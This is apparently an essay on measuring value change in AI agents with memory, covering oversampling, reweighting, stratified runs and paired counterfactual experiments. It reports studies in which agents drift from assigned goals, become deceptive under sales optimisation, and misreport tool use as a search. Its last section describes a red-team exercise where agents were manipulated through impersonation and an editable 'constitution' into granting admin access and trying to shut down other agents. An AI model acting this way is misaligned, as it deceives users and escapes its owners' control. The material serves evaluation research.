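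In a harder version, the agent had to pursue low emissions first and then switch to profit. After a long first phase run by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned fully to the profit goal within ten steps. Most other models recognised the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but didn't sell the environmental shares they had inherited.

This could matter in a long deployment, because a replacement model may inherit its predecessor's notes. The experiment measures whether an agent keeps to an assigned goal, which is closer to values than to reliability. However, it ran within one continuous record, not across sessions, and the pressure was deliberate. Results in a second setting, a simulated emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the environment.

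### Rewards without a crisis

A salesperson on commission can start overselling without a crisis, and so could an agent rewarded every day for sales or engagement. That daily reward is probably the most plausible source of steady pressure in one direction.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Honesty is a value, so the result bears directly on value change. But the percentages are relative increases, which can look large when the starting rate is low. El and Zou also optimised the models directly for success, and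 the pressure towards dishonesty may be much weaker for an agent that only stores notes about satisfied customers.

In some cases, notes about past cases can be enough to change a model's behavior. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models short histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had received. The models often repeated actions that had received good feedback, even when this harmed the person they were supposed to help. One medical agent offered a gunshot victim reassurance and breathing exercises. The average rate of such responses was 71.8%, compared with zero without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the rate doesn't show how often an agent would build up such a history by itself.

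A customer-service agent also built its own history over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. At some point in the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

That is evidence against purely gradual change, although it comes from one agent and ten test questions at each check. It isn't evidence for oversampling, because unreasonable refund requests are common for a support agent. If one session in 60 has this effect, a 300-session run has a 99% chance of including at least one.

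### Replaying real conversations

The best case for representative sampling comes from OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026. Researchers take a random sample of real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader flags bad replies, and their frequency in the sample is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

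In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

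The gap is smaller than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a direction. The researchers also didn't compare replays with a properly weighted oversample. The result shows that raw scores on hand-picked hard cases are a poor guide to real frequencies. This is a good reason to weight an oversample, but it doesn't show that oversampling is a mistake.

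OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, but they did better on 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rates changed most.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. An oversampled study run in the same faulty environment would probably have had the same problem. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have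 been a factor of about 2.5.

There is also direct evidence that a more representative sample gives better forecasts. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Another advantage of recent conversations is that models rarely misclassify them as tests.

### What the replays leave out

Deployment Simulation measures rare responses one reply at a time. Each simulated conversation ends once the new model answers, and the model stores nothing for a later session, so the method can't detect value change. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but several turns of one conversation are very different from months of accumulated memory.

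This also explains how the method can capture rare events without oversampling. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 500 of the support agent's one-in-2,000 crises, and researchers can replay all the conversations at the same time because none depends on another. An agent with memory has to go through its sessions in order. A million sessions would make up 100 complete deployments of 10,000 sessions each, but the customers would have to be simulated, since a recorded customer can't react to a new reply.

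Even for single replies, OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be discovered, occurring in about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would reliably notice a new problem only if it appeared at least ten times. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, a problem must appear 20 times on average for them to be confident of seeing it at least ten times.

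A sample of a million conversations has a 90% chance of containing no example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Missing it hardly matters for one support agent, because only about one deployment in 1,000 would include such a failure. But a company that handles 10 million conversations a day would see one a day on average. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could estimate such risks by sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias.

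## The case for oversampling and reweighting

Since most 300-session runs of the support agent contain no crisis, researchers can make crises more common in the laboratory and then weight each result by how likely it would have been in real use. Williams and colleagues suggested something similar for failures too rare to appear in their replays. The resulting averages are provably correct, and the method has made some tests of driverless cars thousands of times more efficient. But for long runs of an agent with memory, the obvious version of the method wastes most of the runs and estimates results for the laboratory run instead of the deployment. A different design avoids both problems but requires some strong assumptions.

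### How the weights work

Suppose researchers raise the crisis rate from 1 in 2,000 sessions to 1 in 100. Crisis sessions are now 20 times as common as they should be, so each should get a weight of 1/20. Ordinary sessions are slightly too scarce (99% instead of 99.95%), so each should get a weight of 0.9995/0.99, or about 1.0096. With these weights, crises make up 0.05% of the total again.

The same idea works for whole runs. Let x stand for everything that happens in a run, p(x) for the probability of that run under real frequencies, and q(x) for its probability in the study. Let f(x) be what the researchers measure, such as 1 if the agent's values have changed by the end and 0 if they haven't. The researchers do N runs at the study's frequencies and compute

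estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. A run x appears with probability q(x) and, when it does, adds f(x) × p(x)/q(x) to the sum. Multiplying these cancels q(x) and leaves f(x) × p(x), the amount the run would contribute on average in a study at real frequencies. This holds for every possible run, so it also holds for the overall average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the study, although any single study can still be far off.

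The proof needs one condition, that q(x) > 0 wherever f(x) × p(x) isn't zero (Owen 2018, *Monte Carlo*). This means the study must be able to produce every run that would contribute to the estimate. If the study leaves out a certain kind of attack, reweighting can't make up for it.

Nobody could write down the full probability of a run, which includes every word the agent wrote. Fortunately nobody has to. The probability of a run is a product over its sessions, and each session contributes the chance of a crisis, the chance of those particular messages from the customer, and the chance that the agent replies and stores what it did, given its memory at that point. The researchers have changed only the crisis rate, so everything else is identical in p and q and cancels. If r is the real rate, s the study's rate, and the run has k crises in n sessions, then

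weight = (r/s)^k × ((1 − r)/(1 − s))^(n − k).

The cancellation works even though the agent learns during the run, because the agent is equally likely to take a given action after the same history under p and under q. The cancellation holds as long as researchers weight whole runs, not single sessions from the middle of them.

### Radiation shields, cars and telephone networks

Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the idea in two June 1949 reports by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation and the physicist Gerald Goertzel. They belonged to a group calculating how thick shields weaken neutrons and gamma rays. Hardly any simulated particles get through a good shield, so the simulation has to push them towards the regions that matter and correct the results for this afterwards. Kahn and Goertzel first called this "quota sampling". Survey statisticians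 had already been doing much the same for years under another name.

Car crashes pose a similar problem, at about 1.9 per million miles for American drivers. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Most of the simulated vehicles behave as vehicles do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a trained neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. To weight a test drive, they divide the real probability of the manoeuvre at each time step by its probability in the test, then multiply these ratios together.

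In one simulation of a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 drives, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After Feng and colleagues weighted the crashes, the overall crash rate and the rate for each type of crash matched the natural rates to within the study's precision. They needed about 91,000 test drives to reach the same precision as 190 million drives in natural traffic. With a real car and virtual traffic on two test tracks, they needed 156 and 117 drives instead of more than 20 million on each.

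Feng and colleagues warn that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of things the tester alters, so they alter very little. Whenever the traffic behaves naturally, p and q are equal, and that time step multiplies the weight by 1. In the highway simulation, more than 99% of time steps were too safe to be useful for training the network. This approach works because engineers can tell from speeds and distances when a car is about a second away from a possible crash. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close a support agent is to changing its values. Another difference from the agent is that the car doesn't remember its earlier test drives.

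Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied the correction to a program that learns. The program estimated the long-run value of a plan for a telecommunications network joining ten cities, in which each link fails about once in 1,460 days. They assumed a simulator in which they could change only the failure rate, and their algorithm settled on about one failure per link every 54 days. The algorithm multiplied what the learner took from each step by r/s after a failure and by (1 − r)/(1 − s) otherwise, the same two factors as above. They proved that the learner ends up with the same estimates as it would at natural rates. In a smaller test on random environments, an ordinary learner did worse despite taking 2,300 times as many steps.

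A learner can meet far too many rare events and still reach the right conclusions if researchers can scale down each lesson by the right amount. Frank and colleagues could do this because their learner stored its lessons as numbers. If a support agent writes "be more lenient with distressed customers" in its notes, researchers can't reduce that lesson to a twentieth of its strength. The network planner's estimates also didn't affect its actions, because it was evaluating a fixed plan, whereas the support agent acts on its notes.

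### A hundred oversampled runs

Suppose researchers carry out 100 runs of 300 sessions each, and each session has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a crisis. The average run now contains three crises, and 95% of runs contain at least one.

| Crises in the run | Share of the study's runs | Weight of each run | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 17.6 | 86.1% |
| One | 14.9% | 0.87 | 12.9% |
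| Two | 22.4% | 0.043 | 1.0% |
| Three or more | 57.8% | 0.002 or less | 0.05% |

About five of the 100 runs will contain no crisis, and on average they carry 86% of the weight. The 58 or so runs with at least three crises, which the researchers oversampled to obtain, have almost no influence on the result.

Effective sample size measures this waste. It is the number of ordinary, unweighted runs that would give an equally precise average, and the usual formula is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each run. For the 100 runs in this study, the formula would give 100 if all the weights were equal and 1 if one run had all the weight, and it actually gives about 7.

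Owen gives a worse case, a simulation of a ten-task software project that normally takes about 18 days. To estimate the chance that it takes more than 70, he first made every task four times as long on average. The resulting 10,000 samples had an effective sample size of 4.9, and a single sample carried 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. The effective sample size was about 7,470 for 200,000 samples, yet the variance of the estimate he wanted fell by a factor of about 1,200.

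Those last two figures differ because the formula ignores what the researchers are measuring. An oversample that is poor for estimating averages in general can still be excellent for one rare outcome. The support agent needs a separate check, which requires made-up rates of value change. Suppose values have changed by the end of 2% of runs with no crisis, 10% of runs with one, 13% with two and 14% with three or more. The true average for 300-session runs at real frequencies is then 3.1%. A hundred ordinary runs would estimate it with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. A hundred oversampled and weighted runs would have a standard error of 5.6 points, making them only as informative as about 10 ordinary ones. Oversampling does slightly better than ordinary sampling if the researchers care only about value change in runs with a crisis, where 100 oversampled runs are as informative as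 about 127 ordinary ones.

The waste also grows exponentially with length. On average, the squared weight of a run is

(1 + (s − r)²/(s × (1 − s)))^n,

which with these rates is 1.0091^n. That is also roughly how many oversampled runs it takes to match one ordinary run. For 300 sessions the answer is 15, for 600 it is 232, and for 1,000 it is about 8,700. For a full deployment of 10,000 sessions it is about 10^39. Each session puts the weight off by less than 1%, but the errors multiply.

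Researchers can limit this loss by raising the crisis rate only to 1 in 300, which still puts a crisis in 63% of runs and makes 100 runs worth about 48. They could also do half of the runs at the real rate and half at 1 in 100, and weight every run using its probability under the combined scheme. Owen credits this method, called the defensive mixture, to the statistician Tim Hesterberg. No weight can then exceed 2, so the study keeps at least about half of its value however long the runs are. In this example 100 runs are worth 57, but most of that value comes from the 50 runs done at the real rate.

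A larger problem is that even perfect weights would recover only the average for a 300-session run at real frequencies, which is 3.1%. The researchers could have got that number from ordinary 300-session runs. They want to know how the agent will fare over 10,000 sessions, where five crises are typical. Reweighting gives almost no weight to a run with five crises because so many would be extremely rare in 300 sessions, even though such a run may be the laboratory's best approximation to the deployment.

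### Fixing the number of crises in advance

The better design is to decide beforehand how many crises each run will contain. Researchers do a fixed number of runs with no crisis, a fixed number with one, and so on, placing the crises at random among the sessions. They then calculate the rate of value change in each group and average the rates, weighting each by the probability that a deployment contains that many crises. Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling. Owen similarly recommends that mixtures of sampling schemes take an exact number of samples from each scheme rather than leaving the split to chance.

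| Crises | Chance in a 300-session run | Chance in a 10,000-session deployment | Runs with value change (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 0.7% | 2% |
| One | 12.9% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Two | 1.0% | 8.4% | 13% |
| Three or more | 0.05% | 87.5% | 14% |
| **Average rate of value change** | **3.1%** | **13.7%** | |

An unaltered short run would give an estimate that about one agent in 32 changes its values. Weighting the same four rates by the deployment's proportions raises the estimate to about one in seven.

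The weights here don't multiply over sessions, so the waste doesn't grow exponentially. With 25 runs in each group, the standard error of the 13.7% estimate is about 6 percentage points. If the researchers put 85 of the 100 runs in the largest group and five in each of the others, it falls to 3.6 points. The uneven split is therefore better for the forecast, though the even split is better for finding out what the first crisis does.

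The researchers can also recombine the same runs when they learn more about the base rate, without running new ones. If crises are half as common as they thought, the forecast falls to 11.9%, and if they are twice as common, it rises to 14.0%. The forecast changes so little because the invented rates level off after the second crisis. Clustering affects the forecast more. If crises came in waves of five, with one wave per deployment on average, 37% of agents would meet no crisis and the forecast would be about 9.6%. A company with support logs can skip the formula and count how many crises fall in each stretch of 10,000 sessions.

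Deployments in the group with three or more crises contain 5.5 on average. If crises after the third do further harm, researchers who put exactly three in every run will underestimate the danger. They should instead draw the number for each run from the deployment's distribution, which will usually give between three and eight.

The design relies on two assumptions that don't appear in the calculation. One is that only the number of crises matters, not their timing or spacing. The 13.7% forecast is too high if a crisis's effect fades over thousands of ordinary sessions, and too low if the effect takes that long to develop. Because crises are placed at random, researchers can check whether early ones in a run have more effect than late ones, but only over distances of up to 300 sessions.

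The other assumption is that the 9,700 ordinary sessions left out of each run have no effect. The evidence for gradual change makes this hard to accept without a test. If the 2% rate in runs without a crisis comes from a small, constant risk in every ordinary session, that risk alone would change 49% of agents over 10,000 sessions, and crises would account for a minor part of the change. If the 2% instead reflects agents that were going to change within their first few sessions, the rate stays at 2% however long the deployment lasts. Researchers can tell these cases apart by extending some of the runs without a crisis to 600 or 1,200 sessions. At a constant risk, the rate would be nearly 8% by session 1,200.

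### What these methods achieve on language models

Research on language models gives advocates of oversampling their most impressive numbers. Nearly all of it concerns rare responses.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that a model can refuse a harmful request in one reply and comply in another. They put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

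Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of the model. They added a vector to its internal activations that shifts it towards harmful replies, a technique known as activation steering. They then sampled replies from this version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weight is a product over tokens, so it can grow extremely large, as the product over sessions can. One precaution is to let the unsafe model write only the beginning of a reply and have the original model finish it. The later tokens then multiply the weight by exactly 1, as the uneventful moments do in the driving tests. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

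Much rarer events require a larger change to the model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. At first the event never happens, so the training can't reward it directly and instead rewards something that tends to accompany it. If the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, for example, the training might reward any attempt to issue a delete command.

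Yang and colleagues also show where the error in such an estimate comes from. If μ is the true probability of the event, a is its frequency in the altered model and N is the number of samples, then

variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − a)/a + D/a].

The (1 − a)/a term is large when the altered model still rarely produces the event. D measures how unevenly the alteration has amplified the different ways the event can happen. Suppose the original model usually deletes data by one route, and the altered model almost always uses another. Runs that take the usual route are then rare and have very large weights. The oversampled support-agent runs have a similar problem because the study made the ordinary, crisis-free history rare. Training therefore includes a penalty for straying from the original model, which the method adjusts as the effective sample size changes. This isn't a guarantee, because the weights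 can look normal when an important route never appears in the sample.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, including the compute used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for these events were within about a factor of 16 of the truth, averaged over events. That is very accurate for events so rare, but both models tested were small (about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters), because checking hundreds of estimates against known answers would have taken too much compute on larger ones.

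Researchers can also keep the model unchanged and allocate their samples differently. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of the "splitting" methods used in physical simulation. The model starts many replies at once, each with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, the method groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to lead to the event. It copies replies in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the shares so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the sum of the final shares of the replies that contain the event. Since every word comes from the original model, the estimate is unbiased even if the method groups the replies badly.

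Splitting can be less efficient than plain sampling if it sorts unfinished samples badly. For toxic stories with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version in the main comparison was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. It sorted unfinished stories by the model's internal activations early on and by toxicity later. A version that sorted them only by how toxic they already were was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, presumably because the first few words of a story seldom show whether it will become toxic. Splitting also lets researchers reuse the samples if they later widen their definition of a harmful reply. In one test of this, the errors of two rival methods grew to around 60%, while those of the better splitting versions stayed between 1% and 2%.

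Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also borrow a method from physics. They cut a finished story at some point, have a small model write a new ending, and keep or reject the result using a rule biased toward unusual stories. They repeat this with several strengths of bias and combine the results. As a harmless example, they estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none of them.

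Extrapolation avoids oversampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that the model's reply to each request shows some bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores in the test set. Among these, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Extending this line forecasts the score of the riskiest request in a much larger set.

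With 900 requests as the test set, 86% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk among 90,000 requests. Their forecasts of the riskiest request were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. They assume that requests in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution, and they estimate p for one fixed model. An agent with memory does not stay fixed, even if its customers never change, because by the sixth month it is handling requests with months of accumulated notes.

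### Rare situations and a changing agent

All of these methods estimate how likely a given model is to produce a certain reply. A language model calculates the probability of every token it writes, so researchers with access to the model know p exactly and can compute the weights. They can't calculate the probability that a customer contacts the support agent in crisis this way. They have to estimate it from logs, or guess if the event has not happened yet.

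The samples also take little compute. Sampling 500 replies to one request requires generating only 500 short pieces of text, compared with 150,000 conversations for 500 runs of 300 sessions each.

Some researchers do vary the situation. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work by Wu and Hilton, who oversampled random inputs to estimate how often a model's most likely next token is a particular token. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the support agent's problem. It considers a population of users that includes an adjustable share of attackers, and estimates how often a conversation turn ends in a successful jailbreak, meaning that the user gets the model to break its safety policy. The method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones, so an event with a probability of one in 100,000 becomes five steps with a probability of one in ten each. Each step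 brings the conversation nearer to a jailbreak, as measured by the internal activations of a safety model.

When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The share of attackers works like a base rate that researchers can raise or lower. However, the model under attack stays the same throughout, so the result shows how often attacks succeed but not how a successful attack affects the agent's later behaviour.

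Splitting would probably be the easiest of these methods to adapt to an agent that changes, with a saved memory taking the place of an unfinished reply. Researchers could start many runs, stop them every 50 sessions, copy the agents whose notes look most likely to lead to a value change, and drop some of the others. Every surviving history could have happened at natural rates, unlike a run with crises added by hand. But researchers would first need a way to tell from an agent's notes that its values are about to change, and the toxic stories suggest that a poor guess would be worse than none. Splitting also can't make the runs any longer.

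Researchers could also stage a situation and then estimate the probability of a rare response to it. Suppose that after one crisis in 1,000 the support agent writes a note that permanently changes how it treats customers. With five crises per deployment, about one deployment in 200 would contain such a note, so even a study that fixes the number of crises would need hundreds of runs to see it once. But if researchers save the agent's memory just after a crisis, they have a fixed model and a fixed input, which these methods can handle. By Owen's rule of thumb, estimating a probability ε to within about 10% takes 100/ε plain samples, or 100,000 replays here. If steering reduced the number of samples as much as it did for Angell and colleagues, 5,000 to 10,000 replays would be enough. The researchers could then put the note into the agent's memory, switch the steering off, let the agent carry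 on through ordinary sessions, and multiply any change they found by the estimated chance of the note. They would need to repeat this from many different saved memories, since an agent with a year of notes may react to a crisis quite differently from one with a week of them.

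## The case for inserting chosen events

Suppose a support agent starts granting almost every refund, and its log shows a customer in crisis at session 140. The log alone can't show whether the crisis caused the change, because the agent might have become just as generous without it. Researchers who favour inserting events would take two copies of the agent, insert the crisis into one and compare the two. That comparison doesn't depend on how often crises happen in deployment, so the results need no weights.

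In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should test what caused an agent's failure by returning to a saved state, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. Researchers often have a person or a model read the finished record and name the cause instead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that such a label can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. Few papers meet even part of their standard. When two language models classified 41 papers on agent failures, one identified a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other identified three.

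### The paired run, step by step

For the support agent, a paired run could go like this:

1. Run the agent through 150 ordinary sessions, so that it builds up a memory of its own.
2. Save its complete state and make two copies.
3. Give one copy a session with a customer in crisis. Give the other a dull session of about the same length.
4. Continue both copies with the same 150 ordinary customers.
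5. After 1, 10, 50 and 150 of those sessions, test both copies on tasks that have nothing to do with crises, such as a refund request above the $50 limit or a request for another customer's address.

A lasting difference on the unrelated tasks is evidence of value change. If the difference is present after one session but gone after 50, the event's effect was temporary. Das and colleagues tested whether the difference lasted by probing their agents after every ten unrelated sessions, up to 100.

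It is easy to miss part of the state when saving it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots in a benchmark where tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of a language model. Copies restored from identical snapshots matched each other in all 24 states tested. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence that decided which tool calls failed, and saving it too removed every difference. The final scores never differed, so a researcher who compared only scores would have missed the problem. The omission matters less when researchers compare two copies started from the same faulty snapshot, since that comparison is still fair, than when they want to explain what happened to the original agent.

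The dull session in step 3 controls for length, because any long stretch of text can alter how a model behaves. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had a long, real coding session in their context with models that had meaningless filler of the same length. After one representative session, 17 of 23 models had moved at least 0.30 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, away from their usual assistant manner. For example, a model might name Python as its favourite language, when asked about preferences it would normally say it has none. But a session from an unrelated project had a comparable effect, and so did the same session with its contents shuffled, so the shift came from real content in general rather than from particular events. The support agent's control copy should therefore receive a session with an ordinary customer who has an ordinary problem. If it received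 filler, a crisis could look influential simply because it was a real conversation.

For step 5, Ding and colleagues copy the session, ask the test question on the copy and then throw the copy away. If they asked it in the original session, the support agent might store a note about the test refund, and the test would become one of the events under study.

Copying the agent before the event also matters because the comparison then includes both what the agent remembers and what it did during the event. If researchers instead copied the agent after the crisis and deleted the crisis from one copy's memory, they would measure only the effect of what the agent reads. That effect can be large. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, Jiayuan Liu and colleagues replaced the records of agents playing repeated social-dilemma games with invented records of cooperation, and one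 model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. But if the support agent also paid the distressed customer $200, deleting its note about the crisis would not undo the payment. A third copy that goes through the crisis and then loses its note would show how much of the effect depends on the note.

### Why one pair is not enough

*SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies of AI agents, branches runs in this way. In one study of how opinions spread, an eight-step run splits at step 4, and one branch gets a media campaign at step 5. Since the branches share a history and a random seed, the paper attributes any later difference to the campaign alone. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) cautions that branching alone doesn't prove causation and that researchers must still declare their repeats and possible confounders.

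The caution is right for agents built on language models. Two copies of the support agent given the same dull session would probably drift apart too, because one reply worded differently leads to a different note, which changes the next reply. A researcher who compares only one pair can't distinguish this drift from the effect of the crisis.

*Compiled Agency* (2026) illustrates how much results can vary. It paused coding agents that were writing game-playing programs and continued each in two branches, one that kept checking its program on the same set of test games and one that got a fresh set. With Claude Fable 5, the fresh set led to a better program in all nine completed pairs, by 12.4 points on average. With Sonnet 5, eight pairs showed no clear effect. Several of Sonnet 5's branches never used the tests, so changing them could hardly have helped.

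The number of pairs needed to test the support agent depends on the size of the effect. In the invented figures used earlier, values change in 2% of short runs without a crisis and 10% of runs with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 140 copies with the crisis and 140 without. Those copies should come from many separately built memories, because a hundred copies of one agent show only how an agent with that history reacts.

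Forking reduces the number of sessions researchers have to run. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system in which changing one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run means rerunning only the steps from 150 onwards, since the earlier ones come from a stored log. For the support agent, 280 separate runs of 300 sessions would take 84,000 sessions. If researchers instead build 20 memories of 150 sessions each and run seven pairs of copies from each memory for the remaining 150 sessions, the total falls to 45,000. They may need a few more copies if those from the same memory tend to react alike.

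So far this measures one crisis at one moment. Researchers also need to vary:

- the type of event, since a crisis, a strange demand and an attack may leave quite different notes;
- the timing, because a note written at session 5 joins an almost empty memory and one written at session 250 has to compete with hundreds of others;
- the number of events, to see whether a second crisis adds anything to the first;
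- the spacing, because two crises ten sessions apart may lead the agent to a general rule that it wouldn't draw from two crises 200 sessions apart.

Testing four types of event at three times requires 12 groups of 140 copies, even without varying the number of events or their spacing. A sensible study would insert each type once, drop those with no visible effect, and use the rest of its budget to test the others.

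### Replacing a model halfway

Among published studies of agents with memory, the maintenance test by Zhu and colleagues is the closest to this design. At session 30 of 50, they replaced the model that writes and reorganises the agent's memory, while a paired run kept the original. The model that reads the memory and answers questions was the same in both runs, so any difference came from changing the memory-writing model.

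In the paired run, which had no replacement, an agent whose memory GPT-4o-mini regularly consolidated lost 88% of its facts by session 50. The replacement increased that loss by only 7 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the run with the replacement would have blamed it for a decline that was happening anyway.

The direction of the effect was also hard to predict. One kind of agent, which kept its own notes with GPT-4o-mini, retained 21 percentage points more of its stored facts with the replacement than without it. The worst case, the 64% loss mentioned earlier, occurred in a memory that the older Claude Haiku 4.5 had maintained. Zhu and colleagues found that a memory tends to move towards the level the new model would have reached alone, and that a generally stronger model can lose more facts.

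Zhu and colleagues measured the effect 20 sessions after the replacement, longer than most studies wait. But the new model stayed in use throughout, so the event never ended and its effect had no chance to fade. They counted facts, but the same procedure would work for values if researchers replaced the factual questions with tests of what the agent refuses to do.

### Pressure against a stated value

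Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) study something closer to values in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents an instruction that favoured one value over another, then put comments in the code urging the agents to break it. In one experiment, the agent had to pass on customer records without anonymising them, under a valid legal agreement. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that outside auditors had found raw personal data in the output.

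Saebo and colleagues tested privacy against usefulness, security against convenience, and security against efficiency. Each pair had four cells, because the instruction favoured one value or the other and the run either did or didn't include pressure towards the opposite value. They did ten runs per cell with each of three models, 360 in total, and each run had 12 tasks in random order.

The largest shifts were towards privacy and security. When GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check for speed but comments argued for the check, it went from no violations at the start to violating the instruction in every run by the ninth task. When comments favoured privacy, it also went from never violating its instruction to almost always violating it. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke an instruction without pressure, but did so under pressure in two of the three value pairs. Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed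 its instructions, but drifted away from privacy when comments said that anonymised data was less useful.

The conditions without pressure were needed here too, because GPT-5 mini and Grok broke the instruction to write passwords directly into the code more often as the run went on, even with no comments. Saebo and colleagues suspect that the models were failing to follow the instruction rather than deciding against it.

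It is doubtful that any of this is value change. An agent that refuses to put passwords in code after reading a security warning may be acting on a priority it already had, with the comments only giving it a reason to do so. Testing the agent after removing the comments would help settle this, but Saebo and colleagues kept them in place and report no later tasks in a clean codebase. Each cell also has only ten runs, so a cell with no violations is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

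### Two weeks with live agents

The most realistic events came from people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty AI researchers tried to break six live agents over two weeks in February 2026. The agents had email, a chat server, control of their own virtual machines and memory files that persisted between sessions. They could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Some ran on Kimi K2.5 and others on Claude Opus 4.6.

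Several of the encounters had effects that outlasted the conversation.

| What a researcher did | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Asked an agent to keep checking a file | The agent left two background scripts running with nothing to stop them |
| Asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her | Each kept a file about her that grew with every exchange |
| Shamed an agent for naming him in a public post | It removed names from its memory and spent over an hour agreeing to leave the server, until its owner told it to stay |
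| Posed as the owner in a new private channel | The agent wiped its memory files, took a new name and handed over administrator access |
| Got an agent to co-write a "constitution" and save the link | He later edited the document to make the agent remove people from the server and try to shut down other agents |

The shamed agent seemed to have changed its priorities completely, yet one message from its owner reversed its decision to leave. The constitution, by contrast, kept working because the agent's memory pointed to a document that somebody else could edit. Even so, the agent at first refused about half the time when asked to act on it, and the researcher had to reword the instructions until it complied. Because this was a series of interventions, the case doesn't show what effect the original conversation would have had if everybody had then left the agent alone.

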